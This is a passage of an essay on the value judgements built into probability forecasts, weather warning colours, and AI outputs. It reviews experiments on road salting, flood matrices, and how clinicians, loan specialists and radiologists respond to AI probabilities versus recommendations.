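An adviser may also have to report on a scale that someone else designed. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, generalises Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate, and concludes that science advisers have to make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons. With the coloured frost bands, for example, amber starts at 15%, and a forecaster who can say only that the chance is between 12% and 18% still has to choose a colour. If amber would send out the lorries and the colour below it would not, the forecaster will find it hard to ignore which mistake is worse.

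Even rounding can change a decision. If the forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, a 6% chance becomes 10%, and a council that acts at 10% spends £1,000 to avoid an expected loss of £600. A forecaster who always rounded down would instead understate the risk, showing 19% as 10% and 9% as zero.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that advisers can avoid these judgements by weakening what they say. In the dioxin case, scientists could run the calculation under each plausible reading of the slides and report the range of results. They could also state their assumptions openly, for example by saying how much cancer they find if they count borderline growths as malignant. Where they can't justify a probability, they can list the outcomes they can't rule out. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its report authors. It distinguishes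 six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a form of statement for each. Betz wants advice to be value-free because he thinks elected institutions, not experts, should set a society's goals.

Douglas objected in a later book that deciding whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough is also a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can keep hedging until their statement is as secure as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia". People rely on such facts without considering the consequences of being wrong about them.

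In that sense a forecaster can always make a sufficiently cautious statement, but it may not be much use. If the forecaster says only that the chance of frost is between 5% and 35%, a hospital that salts at 5% knows to salt, but the council, whose threshold is 10%, still doesn't know what to do. Hicks and colleagues call this an unavoidable tension between saying more and hedging more. They also answer the democratic worry differently, by saying that scientists can use values the public or its representatives have endorsed instead of their own.

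Defenders of value-free science can accept that reporting probabilities involves some value judgements. Dressel's *Inductive risk* states the ideal as avoiding significant value judgements "as much as possible", which makes it a matter of degree. By that standard, a probability reported with its assumptions is better than a verdict alone, even if neither is perfectly neutral.

### What a predictive model is trained to do

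In machine learning, developers can also make some errors count for more during training, through the *loss function* that penalises the model's errors. Karaca argues that developers of models that sort cases into two classes have to make social value judgements to set these penalties, because the data alone don't determine the model.

Suppose a developer thinks a missed frost is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and so gives frosty nights nine times the weight in training. With a standard loss function such as log loss, this multiplies the odds in the model's output by nine. A true chance of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. If the developer issues a warning whenever the output reaches 50%, the warnings start at a true chance of 10%, which is the right threshold if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. But a council that treats the output as a probability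 and applies its own 10% threshold counts the harm of a miss twice. It will salt whenever the true chance exceeds about 1.2%, and on nights just above that level it will spend £1,000 to avoid an expected loss of about £122.

Developers can avoid this by training without the extra weights and using the threshold to account for how bad each kind of error is. Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that learning algorithms can't be free of values even in principle, because data never determine which general conclusion to draw. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) cautions that some arguments move too quickly from this to social values, since developers often have good theoretical grounds for preferring one algorithm. Leaving out the weights for the sake of accuracy would support his caution. He still concludes that putting such grounds into practice inevitably brings in other values.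 For example, a model with limited data can't be accurate everywhere, and the choice of loss function affects where its errors fall.

Choosing data for the sake of simplicity can hide a value judgement. One of Johnson's examples is a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that ignored metabolic differences between men and women. Treating the male body as standard kept the trials simple, but as a result women took doses that were too high.

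Someone must also decide whether to accept a model as good enough to use, which is the kind of yes-or-no decision Rudner described. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the models scored poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are barely predictable, governments may have less effective policies. If they wrongly conclude that the outcomes can be predicted well, governments may waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help.

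### When the threshold stays fixed and the event changes

The largest value choice may be what to predict. In an invented example, a probation service gives intensive supervision to anyone whose risk is 35% or more. Dan lives in a heavily policed district. He has a 30% chance of committing a crime within two years, and his chance of arrest is 80% if he does and 20% if he doesn't. Lewis lives in a quiet suburb. He has a 40% chance of committing a crime, and his chance of arrest is 50% if he does and 5% if he doesn't. Dan's overall chance of arrest is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and Lewis's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. If the service predicts arrest, only Dan gets intensive supervision, and if it predicts crime, only Lewis does. If Dan's risk of committing a crime is concentrated in the early months, predicting over a shorter period could also put his risk of crime above Lewis's.

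| Predicted event | Dan | Lewis | Supervised at a 35% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two years | 38% | 23% | Dan |
| Crime within two years | 30% | 40% | Lewis |
| Crime within six months | 20% | 12% | Nobody |

Although every probability in the table is correct and the threshold stays the same, which man the service supervises, if any, depends on the event it predicts. Developers have a practical reason to predict arrests, because police records contain arrests and omit undiscovered crimes. But a service that uses the arrest figures to prevent crime will supervise Dan partly because of where the police patrol.

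Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off on the arrest figures that includes Lewis also includes Dan, although Lewis is more likely to commit a crime. The nine-to-one weighting in the frost model is less serious because it leaves the nights in the same order. A council that knew about the weighting could move its cut-off on the output from 10% to 50% and make the same decisions as before. Rounding and coloured bands are between these two in seriousness. They don't reverse the order of any two nights, but they give the same label to nights that a user may need to tell apart.

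The threshold therefore sets how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, for an event that somebody has already defined. If the developer chose the event, the probation service can set the threshold but has no say in whether to count arrests or crimes, or how many months to look ahead. It needs a say in those choices before training begins. At the very least, the developer should label Dan's 38% as a chance of arrest, not a "risk of reoffending", so that the service knows what its threshold applies to.

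## How weather services combine warnings and probabilities

The US National Weather Service has included the chance of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, according to LeClerc's psychology dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The service also issues watches and warnings for floods, hurricanes and tornadoes, and it decides for everyone how serious the danger must be to issue one. LeClerc writes that forecasters often leave the probability out of these warnings because they fear the public will misunderstand it or see it as a sign of incompetence.

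### How a flood gets its colour

The Met Office has issued *impact-based warnings* since 2011 (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, 2023). It colours a warning yellow, amber or red based on what the weather might do to people and property and how likely that is, rather than on wind speed or rainfall alone.

For heavy rain, forecasters first judge how bad the effects could be. In *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?*, the Met Office describes four levels. At the "moderate" level, some homes and vulnerable roads flood. At the "extreme" level, flooding is widespread and may cut communities off for several days. The same amount of rain can be rated differently from week to week, because a small amount may cause flooding after a long wet spell. Forecasters also allow for the time of day and local events,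 and consult the national flood agencies. They then judge how likely the effects are, and a matrix gives the warning colour for each combination of severity and likelihood.

The Flood Forecasting Centre, which issues a daily flood forecast for England and Wales, uses a similar matrix. This is the version in its *Flood Guidance Statement* user guide of April 2026.

| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
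|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The map turns amber for a significant flood only if the likelihood is at least medium, but for a severe flood a low likelihood is enough. This is a coarse version of the cost-loss rule, which sets a lower threshold for acting when a missed event would do more harm. The people who designed the matrix made a judgement for the whole country about how to weigh missed floods against unnecessary warnings, though they never had to write down a cost ratio.

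According to the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide*, the Met Office, the UK's four hydrological agencies and the Flood Forecasting Centre introduced a shared matrix in October 2026. The Met Office led the research behind it, which Lattimore, Millard and colleagues describe in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* (2026). The agencies had been using their matrices in different ways, and Storm Bert was one of the events that led them to be more consistent. Some of the new wording is meant to help phones classify warnings correctly. Phones look for standard words such as "Significant", and the old British labels had put some warnings in the wrong category, according to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*.

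The October change also attached a percentage to each level of likelihood. Three years earlier, Taylor and colleagues had doubted that numbers would be feasible in public impact-based warnings, because the warnings have no consistent numerical threshold. A percentage for "some flooding of homes" is harder to check than one for rain, since somebody has to decide afterwards how much flooding counts. Lattimore and colleagues report that the Flood Forecasting Centre is trialling ensembles (sets of slightly different forecasts) to make its likelihoods more objective.

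### What a colour leaves out

A yellow flood forecast can mean that minor flooding is probable, that significant flooding is possible, or that severe flooding is possible but not expected. The Flood Forecasting Centre tells users to look at the combination of likelihood and severity instead of the colour, because each combination may call for a different response. A commuter might leave ten minutes early for minor flooding, while the manager of a riverside campsite would want to know about even a remote chance of a severe flood. But when Taylor and colleagues were writing, news reports and phone apps typically showed the public only the colour.

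Their own experiment suggests that the missing detail would change how people respond. In 2019 they showed wind warnings to 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber. Some participants saw only a colour. Others also read how likely and severe the effects were, and some of these saw the matrix as well. Those given the details saw two amber warnings, one for moderate effects that were very likely and one for severe effects that were unlikely. They were less concerned by the second warning, trusted it less and were less inclined to protect themselves.

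That could be a problem for a service that wants people to prepare for rare disasters. It could also be a sensible response from people who find precautions expensive. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because participants only reported what they would do in an imaginary storm. To judge whether a format improves decisions, researchers need a task in which preparing needlessly and failing to prepare both have known consequences.

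### The road-salting experiments

*A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) introduced a task in which volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. It found that non-specialists made more profitable and less risky decisions when temperature forecasts came with an estimate of their uncertainty. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) used a version of the task to compare probabilities with categorical advice. LeClerc's dissertation gives the details.

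In the first of three experiments, 304 psychology students each decided whether to salt the roads on 120 winter nights. After each decision they saw the actual temperature. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. The students had a budget of $36,000 for each 30-night month. At the end they received one real dollar for every $1,000 left above $24,000, the amount left by salting every night.

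Every student saw a forecast of the overnight low, such as 35°F. One group saw only this. Two other groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". The last group also got advice from a computerised decision aid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The temperature forecasts were wrong by about 3°F on average on half the nights and by about 6.5°F on the other half.

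Joslyn and LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so that luck with the weather didn't affect the score. The table shows how much each group's average expected cost per night exceeded the lowest possible. The last two columns cover nights close to the threshold, when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 23%.

| Forecast | Extra cost, 3°F errors | Extra cost, 6.5°F errors | Salted when it wasn't worthwhile | Didn't salt when it was worthwhile |
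|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $127 | $459 | 22% | 51% |
| With percentage | $91 | $355 | 10% | 65% |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 21% | 54% |

Advice made no significant difference compared with the temperature alone, but giving the probability improved decisions, whether as a frequency or a percentage. The frequency group also did significantly better than the advice group, while the percentage group's lead was too small to be conclusive. These results come from students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who saw the less accurate ones first, the format made no significant difference, and trust remained lower even after the forecasts improved.

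The drawback of percentages was that students who saw them were the most likely to leave the roads unsalted when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting. Those who said they acted at a particular percentage gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the correct threshold. LeClerc asked 226 students from the groups without advice how they had decided, and only two described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. So most of them had no sound threshold to compare with the probability, even though the instructions gave both costs.

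The second experiment tested whether students would follow the advice if they understood it. Some read an explanation of the 17% calculation, and others read that following the advice would leave them better off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly increased trust or reduced average expected cost. The advice still had some effect, since students who got it alone made fewer mistakes near the threshold than those who saw only the temperature (35% compared with 41%).

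In the third experiment, students who got both the advice and a percentage had an average expected cost of $1,034 a night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. Students who got the advice and a frequency averaged $1,054. Joslyn and LeClerc concluded that advice and probabilities work best together. But this experiment had no group that saw a probability without advice, so the conclusion depends on comparing different experiments. The group with advice and percentages still failed to salt on 60% of the nights just above the threshold.

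### False alarms and trust

Good advice can look bad when people judge it night by night. On the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting on 42, and the temperature reached freezing on only 17 of those. On average, students followed the aid for three nights before abandoning it. Any warning that recommends a cheap precaution has this problem, because it is issued even when the probability of harm is low, which leads to many false alarms.

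Psychologists use the term *cry-wolf effect* for people ceasing to respond to warnings because earlier ones were false alarms. Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Some residents cite false alarms as a reason for ignoring hurricane evacuation orders, but LeClerc describes research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will leave again next time. Forecasters who must give a yes-or-no answer tend to warn too often, because a miss seems worse than a false alarm.

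A service could try to win back trust by raising its threshold, which would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this on 388 students over 60 nights in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. The penalty was now $5,000, so the correct threshold was 20%. The aid advised salting at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of the groups also saw the probability.

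| Aid advises salting at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on costs, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the 20% advice saved $59 a night, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. It also increased compliance by about 0.6 standard deviations and trust by about 0.4, though the trust result was only marginally significant. The experiment provides little evidence about services that rarely give false alarms, because more than half of the warnings were false even at the highest threshold.

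Trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. It was highest on average when the aid advised salting only at a 40% chance of freezing, although anyone who followed that advice would have missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Following it would have had an expected cost of about $1,138 a night, compared with $920 for the 20% advice.

Every group would have done better by always following the 20% advice. Even advice set at 10% or 30% would have cost a student who always followed it only $962.50 a night, less than any group's average. This supports leaving the decision to the adviser when the adviser knows the user's costs. The aid's programmer knew them exactly because every student had the same costs, but a weather service does not have this information about the people it warns. Probabilities helped the students even though their identical costs removed the main theoretical advantage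 of probabilities, which is that people with different costs can use them differently.

### Who can use the numbers

University students may be better with numbers than the general public. In three more road-salting studies, Grounds (2016), *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, looked for people who might be worse off with probabilities. More numerate participants made better decisions with numerical forecasts, but the numbers didn't substantially harm any group. When Grounds left the other personal characteristics out of the analysis, numeracy was associated with better decisions regardless of the forecast format. More numerate people's advantage may therefore come from working out a good strategy as well as from understanding percentages.

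LeClerc describes an earlier experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal mathematics chose between maize and millet. They then spun a wheel whose sections showed the chances of a wet or dry year, and won small cash prizes according to the result. Their choices improved over several rounds.

*Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review of the weather experiments, concludes that the benefit of numbers depends critically on whether the wording suits the decision and the way people think. Taylor and colleagues, who also review later work, find that experiments generally favour giving the uncertainty. In one exception, risk matrices improved understanding and trust but not decisions about costly protection. They also note that many of these studies ask volunteers to decide on behalf of an organisation, which may not show how they would decide about their own journeys.

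Forecasters also worry that people will lose trust when a forecast changes. In an experiment on closing schools for snow, volunteers saw an original forecast and then a revised one. They trusted the forecasts more when the two were inconsistent, perhaps because the inconsistency alerted them to the uncertainty. Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust, but less so when they included the probability of at least six inches of snow. Volunteers who saw that probability also made better decisions.

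### One warning or many thresholds

In an emergency, people may not have time to weigh the consequences of acting. By 2004, US tornado warnings came an average of 13 minutes ahead, according to LeClerc. That is enough time to reach a shelter but leaves little time to decide whether to go. Organisations also need to act together. If a council plans to close a bridge when an amber warning is issued, the ambulance service has to know in advance, even if it would have chosen a different threshold. "We need less data and more decision-level information," Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told atmospheric scientists in 2013.

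However, people don't always follow a plain order. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders, although officials had warned of "certain death". Grounds cites research on the 2009–2011 tornado seasons in which people inside the warned area were no more likely to take shelter than others in the same county. Neither finding shows that a probability would have worked better, because people also stay put for other reasons, such as the cost and trouble of leaving.

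A single standard works badly for people with unusual costs. Suppose a farmer can move sheep off a riverside field for £200, and would lose £10,000 if the field flooded with the sheep there. The farmer should move them once the chance of flooding reaches 2%. The April 2026 matrix counts isolated flooding of low-lying land as a minimal impact, so the map stays green even when forecasters fully expect it. If the forecasters changed the matrix to suit the farmer, the whole county would get yellow warnings for ordinary wet weather. If they told the farmer the probability of the river reaching the field, the farmer could decide without affecting anyone else's warnings.

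Publishing both the warning and the probability is therefore better than publishing only one, provided the warning comes first. People who have never worked out their own threshold can follow the colour, and those with unusual costs can look up the likelihood. The UK comes close to this by putting the matrix in the "Further details" of each warning. The main risk is that some people will see a low percentage and ignore a warning they should have followed, as the students did on nights just above the threshold.

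### Why weather suits probabilities

People who check the forecast every morning get regular practice with probabilities, because they see a 30% chance of rain many times a year and soon find out whether it rained. The students in the road-salting experiments got similar feedback after every decision. Many had already learned some caution from everyday forecasts, since the temperature at which they most often reported salting was 34°F, two degrees above freezing.

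Forecasters also get feedback, which they can use to keep their probabilities calibrated. A thermometer shows whether the night was freezing even if the council salted the roads, so precautions don't spoil the forecasters' records. A probability is especially useful for a cold night because the same night affects thousands of users with different costs.

These advantages are weakest for the most dangerous weather. Someone may live through only one severe flood, too few to learn what a 10% chance of one means, and forecasters have few past cases to check their probabilities against. The main road-salting experiments tested ordinary frosts, with probabilities of at least 8%, so they are better evidence for publishing the chance of frost than for replacing an evacuation order with a percentage.

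## How people decide with AI probabilities and with AI recommendations

The students in the road-salting experiments knew only the forecast and the costs. A doctor or loan officer who consults an AI system usually already has an opinion and has to combine it with the system's output. Some people follow the output too readily (automation bias), and others give it too little weight (under-response). Researchers have measured both mistakes, and the form of the advice affects which one people make.

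### The same information as a flag and as a recommendation

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to handle calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each read eight call summaries about men in a mental-health emergency and chose, for each one, whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

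One group worked without AI. The other four got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The flag appeared exactly when the recommendation groups would have seen advice to call the police. The model, GPT-2, is primitive by current standards, but the experiment tested how people respond to advice, and a more capable model can be biased too.

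Without AI, neither race nor religion made a significant difference to people's choices. With recommendations from the biased model, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, for example, odds 1.54 times as high would mean about 40% for African-American men. With flags from the same model, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

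The next table shows how much a recommendation or flag in favour of calling the police multiplied the odds that people did so. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The flags did little harm mainly because they had little influence. Non-experts didn't respond significantly even to flags from the unbiased model, and clinicians responded to them much less than to recommendations. A hotline that replaced recommendations with flags would therefore avoid much of the harm from a bad model but also lose much of the benefit of a good one. Adam and colleagues measured disparities between groups of callers, not how often people made the right choice, so their results don't show which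 effect would be larger.

A flag, like a recommendation, depends on a threshold that the responder can't see, so a responder who sees a flag can't tell whether the risk of violence is 20% or 80%. The experiment supports softer wording when a model may be biased, but it didn't test whether people make better decisions when given a probability.

### How a recommendation can move the threshold

People responded very differently to the flag and the recommendation, which is odd because both carried the same information. One possible reason is that a recommendation sets a default, and people dislike being wrong after departing from it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person who overrides a recommendation and is wrong suffers an extra loss beyond the ordinary loss from the mistake. The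 extra loss might come from an audit or public criticism, as when a judge releases a defendant against the software's advice and the defendant commits a crime. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and the recommendation gives them a point to measure losses from.

The extra loss enters the threshold formula directly. Write D for the extra loss from a miss after a recommendation to act, and E for the extra loss from a false alarm after a recommendation not to act. The person's thresholds become

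after "act": cFP / (cFP + cFN + D)

after "don't act": (cFP + E) / (cFP + cFN + E)

In the frost example, a false alarm costs the council £1,000 and a miss costs £9,000, so its threshold for salting is 10%. Suppose its duty engineer expects extra blame equivalent to £10,000 if the software advises salting, the engineer leaves the roads unsalted, and they freeze. After the advice "salt tonight", the engineer's threshold falls to 5%. If the engineer also expects blame equivalent to £1,000 for salting needlessly against the advice, the threshold after "don't salt" rises to 18%.

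An engineer who puts the chance of frost anywhere between 5% and 18% will therefore do whatever the software recommends, even after judging the probability correctly and knowing the council's costs. Suppose the engineer has checked the road sensors and, taking everything into account, puts the chance at 7%. Salting then wastes £300 on average, but the engineer will salt if the software recommends it. At 15%, leaving the roads unsalted costs an extra £500 on average, but the engineer will leave them unsalted if the software recommends that.

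An engineer may defer to the software because they believe it too readily, which is automation bias, or because they disagree with it but are afraid to say so. An observer would see the same deference in both cases. Training in how to check the software might help with automation bias, but it wouldn't help an engineer who is afraid to disagree. For that, the council would have to change how it treats reasonable overrides that turn out badly. Replacing the recommendation with a probability may not be enough either. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to test.

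One proposal is to give recommendations less often when people are especially reluctant to override them, and to give none when the system is unsure. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it lets people use their own knowledge of a borderline case without having to override the system. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on the extra loss from overriding a recommendation, which an employer would find hard to measure.

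### When a yes-or-no signal beats a probability

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether hiding part of an AI system's estimate could improve decisions. They recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist made 50 decisions on real past loan applications, approving applicants they expected to repay on time and denying the rest. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The AI model estimated each applicant's probability of repaying and had access to all the application information that the specialists saw.

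Each specialist worked on ten applications in each of five conditions. One condition showed no AI output, one showed the full probability, and three showed a message stating whether the score was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| AI output | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Probability | 70% |
| Yes or no at 30% | 69% |
| Yes or no at 50% | 74% |
| Yes or no at 70% | 67% |

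The 50% signal beat the full probability by 4 percentage points, and specialists who saw the signal decided about 7% faster. The full probability's gain over no AI was too small to be conclusive. Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and deciding only by whether the AI model's probability was above or below 50% would have been right 82% of the time.

The specialists mostly made sensible decisions given their beliefs. They approved applicants to whom they gave more than a 50% chance of repaying and denied the others, which is the correct threshold when wrongly approving and wrongly denying an applicant cost the same. But their beliefs were inaccurate because they gave too much weight to their own reading of the application and too little to the AI model.

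Withholding the AI model's exact probability can help when people give it too little weight. In a simplified example, a specialist approves applicants if the average of their own estimate and the model's is above 50%. They think an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, and the model gives 55%. The specialist knows nothing that the model lacks, so 55% is the better estimate and they should approve. But the average is 45%, so they deny. If they instead see only "Yes, above 50", and know that applicants with that message have an average score of 80%, their average is 57.5% and they approve. The message makes up for the specialist's under-response by grouping a weak case for approval with much stronger ones.

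The same arithmetic explains why the other cut-offs failed. With a cut-off of 70%, the applicant with a score of 55% gets a "No", and the specialist becomes surer of the wrong decision. With a cut-off of 30%, an applicant with a score of 35% gets a "Yes" and may get a loan they are unlikely to repay. Even the 50% cut-off does harm in some cases. A specialist who puts an applicant's chance at 10% would approve the loan after seeing a score of 95%, since the average of the two is 52.5%, but would deny it after seeing only "Yes".

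The experiment's design favoured the yes-or-no signal in two ways. First, the specialists had no private information. A specialist who knew that an applicant had just signed a permanent employment contract would need to combine that news with the model's probability, as the car park owner did when the cloud cleared early. A "No" at the 50% cut-off could mean a probability of 45%, at which the contract might justify a loan, or 5%, at which it probably wouldn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for private information, but they leave the question of whether coarsening then beats the full probability to experiments. They also report that a fact-checking experiment by other researchers found no benefit from coarsening.

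The other favourable condition was that approving a bad loan and refusing a good one cost the same for everybody. Suppose a real lender earns £500 when a borrower repays and loses £2,000 when one doesn't. It should approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A specialist there who followed a "Yes" based on the 50% cut-off would approve an applicant with a 60% chance, losing the lender £500 on average.

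Dreyfuss and Hoong also considered giving each specialist the cut-off that best corrects that person's habits. They estimate that 45% of the specialists would do better with a cut-off of 30% or 70%, and that assigning cut-offs individually would make another 2.5% of decisions correct. The designer would then be using the cut-off to steer a person whose judgement the designer considers faulty, rather than to reflect how bad the two mistakes are. The message is still true because the specialists can see the cut-off, but they would need to know why two colleagues get different answers about the same applicant.

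### Why radiologists gained little from probabilities

Seeing an AI probability sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse, whereas loan specialists who saw the full probability did no worse than those without AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first described in a 2023 working paper, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI system's probabilities for various abnormalities, or both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

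The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it had never seen a clinical history, so an ideal combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate than the system alone. When the radiologists saw the system's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the system's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Adding the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

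The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. The radiologists improved when the system gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. By Blackwell's theorem, extra information cannot make a rational user do worse, because the user could ignore it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the evidence. Their model works with odds:

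log of final odds = b × (log of the AI evidence) + d × (log of own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the system's output should multiply the odds. A rational user would give full weight to both the AI evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). The best-fitting values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. This under-response can't explain why the radiologists sometimes got worse, because someone who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves.

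The losses came from double counting. The radiologist and the AI system look at the same X-ray, so part of what the system reports is evidence the radiologist has already used. In the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the two opinions as independent. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, and the radiologist and the system each put the chance at 30% based only on the same faint shadow. The combined estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who gave the system's opinion full weight as new evidence would reach 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues measured, the result is about 40%, so a radiologist who orders a follow-up at 35% would order one needlessly.

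In this example, radiologists double count evidence, but the resulting error is smaller because they also under-respond to the system. Persuading them to trust the system more, without helping them see where its evidence overlaps with theirs, would move them from 40% towards 62%. A simple explanation may not be enough to show them the overlap, because the participants had already learned that the system used only the X-ray and had seen 50 practice cases with its output.

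Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when double counting outweighs the benefit of advice. The result depends on how much of the AI system's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, people benefit from the advice even if they combine it badly with what they know. If it is moderate, a weak system makes their decisions worse and a strong one improves them. If it is large, the best decision comes from either the person alone or the system alone. In the loan experiment, the model had all the information the specialists had, and it did better alone than the specialists did in any condition.

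### What people do with a bare recommendation

How far a recommendation without a probability moves people depends on what they already believe. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to look at photographs of faces and estimate how likely each person was to be over 21. An on-screen AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of initial and revised estimates, people moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation.

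People changed their estimates most when a recommendation contradicted a strong opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. After the recommendation "More likely Over 21", people who already put the chance of "Over 21" above about 62% didn't change their estimates on average. They seem to have checked whether their belief was consistent with the recommendation and kept it if it was. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI assistant was didn't remove the pattern.

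This matters when the threshold isn't 50%. Suppose a doorman admits people only if he is at least 80% sure that they are over 21, and he is 70% sure about someone. If the AI assistant is right three times out of four, and its evidence is independent of his, "More likely Over 21" should raise his estimate to 88%. A doorman who behaves like the participants stays near 70% and turns the person away. The recommendation helps people on the wrong side of 50%, but it does little for people on the right side who need to be more certain.

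Doctors in one experiment used recommendations more flexibly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each case, the physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI model had estimated the risk of death under 12 possible plans. Depending on their group, the physicians saw the plan with the lowest predicted risk, two or three "options to consider", or one to three "options to avoid". Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

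The researchers chose complex cases, where the AI model was weak. Always following its recommended plan would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that plan chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those given options to consider, 42.9% for those given options to avoid, and 47.1% for those without AI. Only the difference between the recommended plan and the options to avoid was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that any form of advice was better than no advice.

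The physicians given a single plan often changed it slightly. When it was poor, they tended to choose a similar plan, such as the same drugs with a different amount of fluid, and similar plans were much more likely to be the best choice than less similar ones. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. But the physicians still showed some automation bias, because the recommendation made them more likely to adopt the exact plan it named, and about equally so whether that plan was poor or good.

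This seems to contradict the crisis-hotline experiment, in which recommendations caused the harm. One difference is that a physician can accept part of a treatment plan, while a hotline worker has to choose between the police and medical help. Another is that the sepsis recommendations were often wrong but not consistently biased against one group of patients. A physician can notice and correct a plan that involves too much fluid, but a hotline worker would have to notice a pattern across many calls to detect the model's bias.

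### Emergencies and explanations

An emergency leaves less time for adjustments like these. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 medical providers from six US health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The providers decided under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with an AI synthesis of the patient's information, or with the synthesis and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI output and made some recommendations wrong.

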